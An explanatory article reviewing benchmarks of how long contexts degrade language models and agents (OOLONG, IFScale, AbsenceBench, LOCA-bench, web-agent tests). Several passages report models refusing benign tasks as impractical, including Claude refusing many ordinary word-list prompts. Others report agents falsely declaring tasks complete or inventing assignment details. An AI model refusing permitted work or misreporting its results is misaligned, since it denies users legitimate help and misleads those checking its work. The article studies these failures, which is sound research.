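A count that is off by one scores 0.75, and a count that is off by ten scores 0.06. This is reasonable for a list of 20 reviews, but if there are 1,250 positive reviews, an answer of 1,240 also scores 0.06, even though it is less than 1% off and would satisfy many users. Longer inputs have larger counts, so the scoring rule becomes stricter in relative terms, which causes part of the decline on number questions. Questions whose answer is a label or a date don't have this problem.

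Another reason not to attribute the whole decline to context rot is that the task grows with the input. Sixteen times as much text contains roughly sixteen times as many reviews to classify, and a person would also make more mistakes with that many.

To find out which part of the task caused the trouble, Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct category beside each text, so the models only had to find the relevant lines and count. This raised the scores of the four models tested by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain did not consistently increase with input length. The models could evidently classify the texts but couldn't reliably keep track of the results.

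Some of the failures were refusals to answer. With 256,000 tokens of input, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Overall, GPT-5 answered about 37% of all the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. GPT-5.2 typically described the task as impossible or impractical. Its higher accuracy on the questions it attempted may only mean that those questions were easier. The benchmark gives no credit for refusing, although an open refusal can be better than a confident wrong number for someone who needs a reliable total.

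Gemini 3 Pro used up its entire output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing on 45% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, but on only 11.8% at 512,000. Bertsch and colleagues don't know why the rate was lower for the longer inputs. Asking for more reasoning doesn't reliably improve results. High effort helped GPT-5-nano only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens, perhaps because a model can write out a category for each line only while it has room to do so.

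The other half of the benchmark, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts from a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game, for four to five hours per episode. Fans had already counted the dice rolls and spells by hand. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on single episodes and 36.5 on sets of three, which total about 175,000 tokens. When GPT-5 had up to five steps with a keyword search tool instead of the full transcript in its context window, it scored 16 to 18 points lower. Players discuss the same spell for many turns or change an event afterwards, so a search can easily return too many mentions or too few.

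A program could solve much of OOLONG-synth by having a model classify the reviews one at a time and adding up the results in ordinary code. Recursive systems that divide up the input in a similar way score well. A later variant, OOLONG-Pairs, asks about pairs, such as which two users both wrote a certain kind of text. Even the divided approach is laborious there, because 2,500 entries form about 3.1 million pairs.

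### How extra text dilutes attention

How much weight irrelevant text takes from relevant text depends on how much of it there is and how well it matches the query. Suppose one token carries the fact that the model needs. Its score is higher by a margin $m$ than the scores of $n$ other tokens, which are all equal. The softmax formula then gives the relevant token the weight

$$w = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n}$$

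With a margin of 6.91, $e^m$ is about 1,000, so the token gets half of the total weight against 1,000 competitors. The middle column below shows the token's weight as the text grows and the margin stays fixed. The last column shows the margin needed to keep the weight at one half.

| Competing tokens | Weight with a margin of 6.91 | Margin needed for a weight of 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 50% | 6.91 |
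| 10,000 | 9.1% | 9.21 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 11.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 13.82 |

A match that dominated the attention average in a shorter context contributes only a thousandth of it at a million tokens. To offset this dilution, the match's score must exceed the others by a margin of only $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The margin rises by 2.30 for each tenfold increase in length, so it doubles between a thousand tokens and a million. A model that learns to make sharper distinctions can therefore offset the dilution, which sets no fixed limit on the length of the window.

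Similar items draw more attention away from the right one than plain filler does. If seven near-copies of the right poem each score only 1 below it, each gets $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its weight, which leaves the right poem with 28% of the total before any other text counts. It would take almost 2,600 filler tokens, each scoring 6.91 below the right poem, to reduce its share as much. This calculation describes a single attention head, and a whole model can narrow its choice in stages. Still, the calculation suggests why a model that easily finds a single poem can struggle to find the right one among eight similar poems.

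Experiments with distractors support this. For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models. One experiment hid a needle in a long text along with sentences on the same subject that didn't answer the question. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and some did more harm than others. *UNREAL* (2026) found a similar effect on NoLiMa. The researchers always included the passage with the answer, then added either random passages or passages that a search system had selected as relevant. The selected passages lowered the score more, and the gap widened as more were added. An agent that fills its window with search results is collecting this kind of distractor.

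The models Chroma tested are now old. Astra scored perfectly on MRCR inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, each with seven near-copies of the right item. This shows that the best model can now handle at least one strong kind of distractor at lengths where its predecessors failed.

### When the extra text is blank

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer inputs hurt performance even when the added text is blank and so cannot distract the model. It uses short problems that models could already solve, such as school mathematics, programming exercises and adding up three variables from a list of 50. The information comes at the start and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of other material in between.

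With essays as filler, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, got much worse at solving the problems but could still copy out the text almost perfectly. Llama exactly reproduced the information in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems extended to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task when spaces replaced the essays.

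Du and colleagues also masked the filler so that it received no attention weight, which rules out dilution. Llama's score on the addition task still fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens, and Mistral's on school mathematics fell from 64.5% to 49.4%. The only remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the information and the question. They suspect that the models had seen too few such distances in training.

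When the researchers put the spaces first and kept the information directly beside the question, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. The model could attend to the spaces here, so dilution may have contributed. Together, the two experiments suggest that length reduces accuracy in more than one way, though neither removes both the extra tokens and the extra distance.

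The phrase "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title also slightly overstates the result. The researchers asked for the exact copy in a separate run from the one in which the model solved the problem. A model that can recite a text on request may still fail to use it while doing another task. They also checked this only for the two small models, because the larger commercial ones sometimes refused to recite.

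Those commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 spaces in the input, GPT-4o still had a perfect score on the addition task and lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. By then, size and training had evidently removed much of the damage at this length. MRCR results suggest further progress since, but the questions only require the model to find an item and copy it. They don't show whether Astra reasons as well about a fact from half a million tokens back as about the same fact in a short message, which is the comparison Du and colleagues made.

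The proposed remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant information, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only that copy and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a harder question-answering test. The method depends on the model finding the right text, and it barely shortens the prompt when most of the text is relevant. For a typical OOLONG question, the model would have to copy out almost the entire input.

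## Instructions left out and gaps not noticed

Models can omit instructions even when the input is short. A list of 500 one-line instructions is roughly 5,000 tokens, about half a percent of a million-token window. In 2025, the best of 20 models failed to follow almost a third of the instructions in such a list.

### Five hundred words in one report

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called IFScale. The model writes a business report, and each instruction names a word the report must contain, such as "accountability". The researchers took the words from American companies' annual filings and raised the number of instructions from 10 to 500 in steps of ten, with five runs at each step. A program searched each report for the exact words. The table shows the percentage of words it found for seven of the models.

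| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | Omitted words per altered word, at 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 | 7.0 |
| o3, high effort | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 | 6.3 |
| Grok 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 44.6 | 5.8 |
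| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 | 14.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100.0 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 34.9 |

OpenAI's o3 scored almost as well at 250 words as at the start, then dropped 35 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell fairly steadily. Llama 4 Scout had already lost almost half its score at 50 words. Models that reason before they answer generally did better, but Grok 3 came close to o3 without reasoning first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also beat the newer Opus 4.

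Even a high average can hide a problem for users who need every instruction obeyed. With 100 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 1.6 per report. If each word had the same independent chance of success, the chance of a complete report would be

$$0.984^{100} \approx 0.20$$

or one in five. The chances probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but *Instruction Capacity* (2026) also describes a sharp fall in how often models satisfy all their requirements together as the number grows.

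Most failures on long lists were omissions. With 500 required words, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 155, leaving out about 136 and altering about 19, for example by writing "strategic" instead of the required "strategy". GPT-4o altered more words than it omitted when the list had 50 instructions, but at 500 it omitted 14 for each one it altered. These ratios depend on a rather strict rule that counts a word as altered only if at least the first 80% of its letters appear. Under that rule, writing "accountable" for "accountability" would be an omission, even though the paper gives this pair as an example of an alteration. Some of the recorded omissions may therefore be near misses.

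Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested whether early instructions had an advantage by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. A ratio of 1 means no advantage. GPT-4.1 mini's ratio was 3.4 at 100 instructions and 1.6 at 500. Across the models, the advantage tended to peak at 150 to 200 instructions and then shrink. The researchers interpret this as a shift from favouring some instructions to failing evenly across all of them.

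Part of that shrinkage is arithmetic. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that already misses 80% of the first third can't have a ratio above 1.25. Llama 4 Scout, which missed 93% of the words at 500, had a ratio of 1.05. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had more room and still had ratios of about 1.7 to 1.8, so putting the important instructions first might help stronger models even on the longest lists. (The ratio ignores the middle third, so it can't reveal a U-shaped curve like the one in the document tests.)

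A model can omit a word without having lost track of it. When the list had 500 words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list. Its reports also became less coherent. A model that tends to write short, readable reports will omit words for lack of space, and counting the missing words can't distinguish those omissions from forgetting.

### A longer list for newer models

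Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026. According to its report *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), three of the original models gave much the same results as before, within about 10 points at 500 words. The 500-word list was too easy for the newer models, which scored 100%, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words and kept lengthening the list.

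DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and dropped nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 dipped once, at 4,000, but included 99% at 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000.

Beyond those lengths, the failures often differed from those in 2025. Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, much as Gemini 3 Pro had done on OOLONG. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the full report was impractical. Claude refused many prompts outright, apparently because a long enough list of random words contains some that sound dangerous together, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize removed such words and tried again, but still had to repeat many runs.

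The company has a commercial interest in the subject and had not published a formal paper. It made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek, so the exact points at which they failed are uncertain. But chance can't explain an improvement from 69% to 100% at 500 words, and a difference in method is unlikely to explain it because the old results were replicated. Newer models still made omissions on this task, but they started making them on lists of thousands of words rather than a few hundred.

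*LIFT* (2026) tested more varied constraints than the simple instruction to include a word. They included rules about lists, tables and letter case, and each applied to a section of a document. The study kept the number of constraints in each section fixed and added more elsewhere. GPT-5.5 lost 1.5% per step and Kimi K3 almost nothing, compared with 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano. The strongest models therefore seem able to keep distant instructions from interfering with local ones, although that is a narrower skill than obeying thousands at once.

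### Finding what is missing

An agent that checks its own work has to notice what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple version of this by giving models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, then asking them to list the missing lines. The texts were number sequences, poems and proposed code changes from GitHub. For example, if the original is 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy is 117, 125, 129, the answer is 121. Inputs averaged 5,000 tokens, and a short conventional program could solve every task.

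The score, called F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the listed lines that are really missing, with recall $R$, the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 10 lines are missing and the model lists 12, of which 8 are right, $P$ is 0.67, $R$ is 0.80 and the score is 73%. A model that copies out the whole original finds every missing line but scores 18%, because 90% of the lines it lists aren't missing.

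| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Mixtral had a perfect score on the needle-in-a-haystack test at the same length. Reasoning raised Gemini's average score by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but the two models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens on average, more than the whole input. Fu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models partly reconstruct the original text as they look for gaps.

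The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest this is because consecutive missing lines are easier to reproduce than scattered ones. The scoring must also contribute, because a model that copies out everything scores 67% when half the lines are missing but 18% when a tenth are.

To check whether omissions were the problem, the researchers ran the reverse test on three models, inserting lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code instead of deleting lines. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, far above their scores for deletions. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because a reader can spot a sentence about Harry Potter in a code change without seeing the original, but has to compare the two texts to find a deleted line. Lines from a similar poem or program would have made a fairer control.

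### Whether attention has anything to point to

Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from how attention works. A query can match a line inserted into the copy through the line's keys (the labels on its tokens), but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy to match. The model can search the copy for a line from the original, but because attention weights always sum to one, even a failed search returns a mixture of whatever is there. The model then has to infer from a poor match that the line is absent.

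The researchers tested this by putting a placeholder, the words "missing line" in angle brackets, wherever they had deleted something.

| Model | Average without placeholders | With placeholders | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 52.1 | 26% |

A row of underscores helped too, though less. These large gains are what the hypothesis predicts, but the placeholder also makes the task much easier in other ways. It shows how many gaps there are and where, so the model no longer has to compare the texts line by line. It only has to find the marker, note the line before it and copy the next line from the original. Placeholders would therefore also help if the model's difficulty was in comparing the texts.

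Even with every gap marked, Claude scored only 64.9% on code changes and GPT-4.1 mini 52.1% overall, so something other than the lack of a target for attention must account for much of the failure. Without any placeholders, the best reasoning models scored over 95% on numbers, so attention evidently doesn't make the task impossible. The hypothesis is a plausible partial explanation, but Fu and colleagues didn't measure attention weights, which would test it more directly.

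AbsenceBench appears to have no published scores for 2026 models. In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed the original 14 models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top. Given how much IFScale scores rose in a year, the 2025 AbsenceBench results are a poor guide to how a current flagship model would do.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the wider problem persists when models have no complete original to compare with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* had models review lists of acceptable answers with planted errors. On one set of lists, a frontier model caught wrongly added items 28 percentage points more often than its false alarms would explain. For missing items, the margin was only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

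*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found something similar in AI-written clinical notes. A panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Placeholders can't help here, because anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission. An automated search for a better checking prompt produced a more practical method, which is to list what the note should contain and look for each item. Using this method, the inbox agent would go through all 30 messages and record whether each has a deadline, instead of asking at the end whether it missed any.

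### Commands and prohibitions over many turns

The IFScale instructions all require something to be present, but a user's side constraints are often prohibitions. Gamage's experiment tested both kinds of rule over conversations of up to 25 turns. In its best-known result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, while its compliance with a requirement to include the incident number stayed at 100%. Those are only two of the experiment's eight rules. The table gives compliance with all eight at turn 5 and turn 25, in runs without the added tool definitions.

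| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron Super 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End with an audit marker | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| No headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
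| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

The models kept following most prohibitions well. Only the ban on bullet points saw compliance fall by more than 10 points in all three models, though Mistral also started using code blocks. Qwen often left out the required audit marker, so "prohibitions decay and commands persist" is too broad a summary.

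Gemma 4 31B, the fourth model with results for each rule, obeyed every rule without the added tools and broke the bullet-point ban only twice with them. For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only how often a report broke at least one rule. That rate did not rise steadily with the added tools for GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3 Haiku tended to do worse late in the conversation, though unevenly. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in nearly every report from the start, so they had almost no room to get worse. Most of these figures come from 30 trials, so a single trial changes them by more than 3 percentage points.

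### Why a command may outlast a prohibition

A model that obeys the rule about "STATUS:" puts the word at the top of its reply. After 15 turns the conversation contains more than a dozen examples, and a model that predicts how a text continues will tend to produce another, even if it gives little weight to the original rule. Obeying a prohibition, such as the ban on bullet points, usually doesn't leave a visible reminder in the conversation the way obeying a command does.

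Gamage thinks such traces partly explain why commands last, but he attributes the decline of prohibitions mainly to diluted attention, the effect described in the previous section. He argues that if traces were the whole explanation, compliance with commands should be high from turn 5, and in Nemotron it wasn't. This objection seems weak, because traces take time to accumulate. One would roughly expect a shaky start followed by improvement, and Nemotron's compliance with all three commands did rise. Qwen's trouble with the audit marker also fits the trace explanation, since a model that often omits the marker early on has fewer replies with it to copy and more without it.

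The visible-trace explanation doesn't predict which prohibitions fail. Avoiding "however" leaves no trace either, yet the models nearly always managed it. The bullet-point rule was worded as "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", so obeying it could leave numbered lists as a trace. Habit is probably part of the explanation, since bullet points and code blocks are common in technical reports. Once a model has used bullet points at turn 10, they are also in the context at turn 16 as an example of the wrong behaviour. Gamage proposes rerunning the late turns with an artificial history of perfect replies, which would help to separate these causes.

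The design has other limits. From turn 6 on, every user message is the same prompt to continue investigating, with only the step number changed, and the tools return fixed results. Real work is more varied, which could make the rules easier or harder to keep track of. Longer reports also give the model more chances to break a rule, and Gamage didn't adjust for length.

Even newer models can stop following both kinds of rule. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 recommending $349 headphones eight turns after being told never to recommend anything over $50. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to write every response as a numbered list of three items, switched to prose six turns later, although the format should have left a clear trace in the conversation. The paper presents these as examples of typical failures, so they don't show how often either model fails.

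Repeating the rules is the simplest remedy. *Instruction Capacity* reports that restating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. Gamage recommends restating bans before a model reaches its "safe turn depth", about 10 turns for Mistral and 7 for Qwen. But he defines that depth as the point where compliance falls to 50%, which is much too late for a rule like "don't delete anything until I confirm". If visible traces of compliance help a model keep following a rule, it might also help to turn the ban into a command, such as ending each turn with "Nothing deleted without confirmation". Gamage didn't test this. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) examines a separate fault, the loss of a ban in a summary.

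Asking the model to keep track of its own rules is less promising, at least with small models. *StateWise* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. When the researchers asked it to write out the current rules before each answer, compliance dropped by a further 21 percentage points. The model left out some rules and invented others, and its list matched the correct one only 0.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that a conventional program should keep the list.

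## Office tasks in a growing workplace

In most of the tests so far, the model received the whole text at once. An agent starts with a request and a set of tools, and much of what enters its context window depends on what it decides to open. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents in this situation. It kept each office task the same but increased the surrounding mail, spreadsheets and course pages from about 8,000 tokens to 256,000.

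### An exam timetable, from request to score

LOCA-bench has 15 tasks, such as checking invoices or finding products that are low in stock. They run on local imitations of services like Google Calendar, the database BigQuery and the online-shop software WooCommerce, so the researchers control everything the agent can find.

One task is to compile a timetable of final exams. Some exam dates are in announcements on Canvas, a website where universities post course material, and others are in e-mails. The agent has to read both, look up each exam's course in Canvas, allow for exceptions such as exempt courses, and list the required exams in an Excel file by start time. A program then compares the file with the correct timetable and scores it 1 or 0. If five exams are in announcements and three are in e-mails, an agent that reads only the announcements scores 0, even if it gets those five right.

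A generator enlarges the workplace by adding courses, exams, announcements and e-mails from templates, including irrelevant ones. A script measures the workplace's size by calling the tools, collecting everything an agent would need to read and counting the tokens. Every task has five versions at each of seven sizes, which gives 75 runs per model at each size.

### Accuracy at each size

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with window sizes and workplace sizes in thousands of tokens. The last column is a straight-line estimate of the workplace size at which accuracy falls to 50%.

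| Model | Window | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 256 | 50% at |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 400 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 130 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 28 |
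| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050 | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 23 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 22 |

For Opus 4.5, which passed 50% between 64,000 and 96,000 tokens, the estimate is

$$64 + 32 \times \frac{65.3 - 50}{65.3 - 45.3} \approx 88$$

With 75 runs, chance can easily move a score near 50% by 6 points. That would shift the estimate by about 10,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and about 24,000 for GPT-5.2, whose curve is flatter, so the order of the two is uncertain. A fixed 50% mark also favours a model with a high initial score. Opus 4.5 had lost half of its initial score at about 92,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2 did not reach that point until about 148,000.

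The published average for Opus 4.5, 68.1%, appears to leave out the result at 256,000 tokens. The mean of its other six scores is 68.1%, and the mean of all seven is 60.5%. The other models' averages do include the largest size, so the scores at each size are a better basis for comparison. (Opus 4.5's 34.0% is also an impossible result for 75 runs that each pass or fail, so some runs may be missing there.)

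### Truncation and extra work

When a model's history outgrew its window, the scaffold cut the oldest part and kept the newest. Zeng and colleagues mention no exception for the user's request, which comes at the start. At the largest workplace size, Opus 4.5 averaged 1.84 million tokens per run, nine times its window. Tool results made up 1.54 million of those tokens, six times the size of the workplace, so the agent must have repeatedly fetched much of the same material after the scaffold had cut it. DeepSeek's score dropped by 29 points as the workplace grew from 64,000 to 96,000 tokens and its average run grew from 130,000 tokens, the size of its window, to about 254,000. For these two models, the scores in the right-hand columns partly reflect truncation.

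Truncation can't explain the whole pattern, though. Gemini 3 Flash had a million-token context window and used about 142,000 tokens in an average run at the largest size, yet its score fell from 64.0% to 17.3%. GPT-5.2's average run also filled less than half of its window.

As with OOLONG, longer inputs also require more work, and an error on one exam makes the whole timetable count as a failure, so context rot may not explain all of the remaining decline. The researchers report no comparison that isolates context rot by keeping the number of exams constant and adding only irrelevant mail.

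### What the agents got wrong

Zeng and colleagues read through the runs and describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in small workplaces. They give one example of each but no counts.

In the exam task, the model had trouble combining sources. It ignored the e-mails, never opened the Canvas page that links exams to courses, and entered only the exams from the announcements.

Another task was to analyse a test of two versions of a homepage and record the results in an existing file without changing its column names. The correct heading was "A_conversion %", but the agent wrote "A_conversion_pct". According to the paper's text, the agent didn't inspect the file, but the printed record of the run includes a call to read it. If that call succeeded, the correct heading was in the context window and the agent failed to use it.

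In a task about factory sensors, the agent retrieved the correct vibration reading for a machine, 1.61, but later typed 2.46 into its own code. The normal range was 0.5 to 2.0, so the report listed a healthy machine as faulty. This is a wrong action rather than an omission, and a reviewer could find it by comparing the report with the database.

The error in the remaining example is harder to notice. The agent had to list all of an online shop's products that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent requested the product list, received the first 100, found no match among them and stopped, leaving the results file empty.

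### Stopping before the search is complete

The shop agent didn't request the next page, so the other products never entered its context window. The omission therefore wasn't caused by the model overlooking them or the scaffold cutting or summarising them. A test that supplies the whole text can't detect this kind of omission. A larger window would have room for the next page, but the agent would still have to request it.

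Zeng and colleagues think the model treated the list as the whole catalogue because it was so long. Or the agent may never check for a second page. That habit does no harm in a shop with fewer than 100 products, so growth would only reveal a fault that was already there. A single run can't show which explanation is right.

The number of tool calls gives broader evidence. The last column of the table shows the amount of text the tools returned divided by the size of the workplace.

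| Model | Tool calls, smallest workplace | Tool calls, largest | Tool output at the largest size | Output relative to workplace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8 | 42.4 | 125,000 tokens | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9 | 33.7 | 138,000 | 54% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 24.4 | 39.0 | 87,000 | 34% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.3 | 36.0 | 73,000 | 29% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 19.9 | 33.4 | 53,000 | 21% |

The workplace became 32 times larger, but these agents made fewer than twice as many calls. Even if they never opened the same material twice, they can't have read more than about half of the workplace's material directly. Much of the unread material probably mattered, since accuracy was between 2.7% and 21.3%. Leaving material unread isn't always a mistake, though, because a good database query returns only the relevant rows.

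*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), the benchmark from which LOCA-bench adapted its tasks, found that tasks with more steps generally had lower success rates, but suggested that part of the difficulty might come from models finishing before they had explored enough. Most models also succeeded less often in runs where a tool returned an overlong result.

### Which changes to the scaffold helped

Zeng and colleagues also tried six ways of managing the context at 128,000 tokens. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

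| Change | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Tell the model how much space is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Files for notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

One task is worth 1.3 points, so most of the differences are only a few tasks. Calling tools from code is the only change that clearly helped all three models. The model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns just the final result. In one run, the program kept requesting pages of products until one came back with fewer than 100, a step the failed shop agent left out. Calling tools from code also shortened the average run, from 141,000 tokens to 102,000 for GPT-5.2.

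Notes and a count of the remaining context space helped the two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but not DeepSeek. Deleting or summarising old material made little difference, but this was a weak test of those methods. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, they took effect only at 200,000 tokens, and the average run without them was shorter than that.

More elaborate software can also lower scores. Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of tool calls from code, but fell to 26.7% in Anthropic's agent framework. In that framework, the model handed parts of the work to subagents (separate runs of the model) without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to start again, and sometimes invented details of quizzes and assignments.

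### Newer models on the same tasks

Scores have risen a great deal since February 2026. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-Max in August with four ways of handling its history.

| Scaffold | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Periodic summaries | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Old history removed, with a tool to recall it | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| Tools called from code | 89.3% | 85.3% |
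| Scroll | 89.3% | 86.7% |

Scroll, the researchers' own system, keeps the full history in a log outside the window and lets the model search it with code. At the largest size, it solved only one more of the 75 tasks than plain tool calls from code did, so most of its advantage over summaries seems to come from using code. The model matters at least as much. Even with ordinary summaries, Qwen3.8-Max completed three times as many tasks as GPT-5.2 at 256,000 tokens, but its score still fell 21 points between the two sizes.

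With Scroll, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 58.7% at the largest size and Kimi K2.7 scored 32.0%. The weaker models made more errors in their code or stopped too soon on tasks that required combining many results. So in 2026, at least the weaker models still stopped early. Lin and colleagues ran each task once, and several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. They didn't test Scroll with any Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so the results don't show how the leading models in those families would do.

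*Folio* (2026) enlarges the test again by giving DeepSeek V4 Pro 15 of the tasks in a single session, so each later task begins with the history of the earlier ones. In 60 of the 75 tasks, the system had to shorten this history at least once, typically when it reached about 242,000 tokens.

### Web agents with old errands in their history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, had already studied agents that carry unrelated tasks in their history. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, and the second part made sense only with information from the first. For example, a user might look for hotels near an airport and later ask for restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of other tasks between the two parts until the history reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

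GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, while that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell only from 46.2% to 21.2%. The paper's summary of the result, a fall from 40–50% to less than 10%, is therefore accurate for GPT-4.1 but not for o4-mini.

Besides lengthening the context with the inserted records, the researchers left the browser on the last unrelated website, so the agent had to work out that it should go somewhere else. Without inserted records, it didn't have this problem. GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right site in 72% of its runs, and Claude 3.7 in 48%. Often the agent continued with the most recent unrelated task. In one example, the agent was supposed to find the map of a Six Flags amusement park in Mexico, but it tended to keep looking for restaurants on Yelp.

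Agents also failed after finding the right site. One went back to a cruise company's website but forgot that the user wanted a cruise from Miami to the Bahamas, ran a general search and declared the task complete. Claude 3.7 falsely declared success in 16% of its runs and GPT-4.1 in 7%. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more often repeated the same useless action until they reached the step limit, in about 44% and 43% of runs. At 150,000 tokens, three of the four models did modestly better when they summarised the relevant history before each step.

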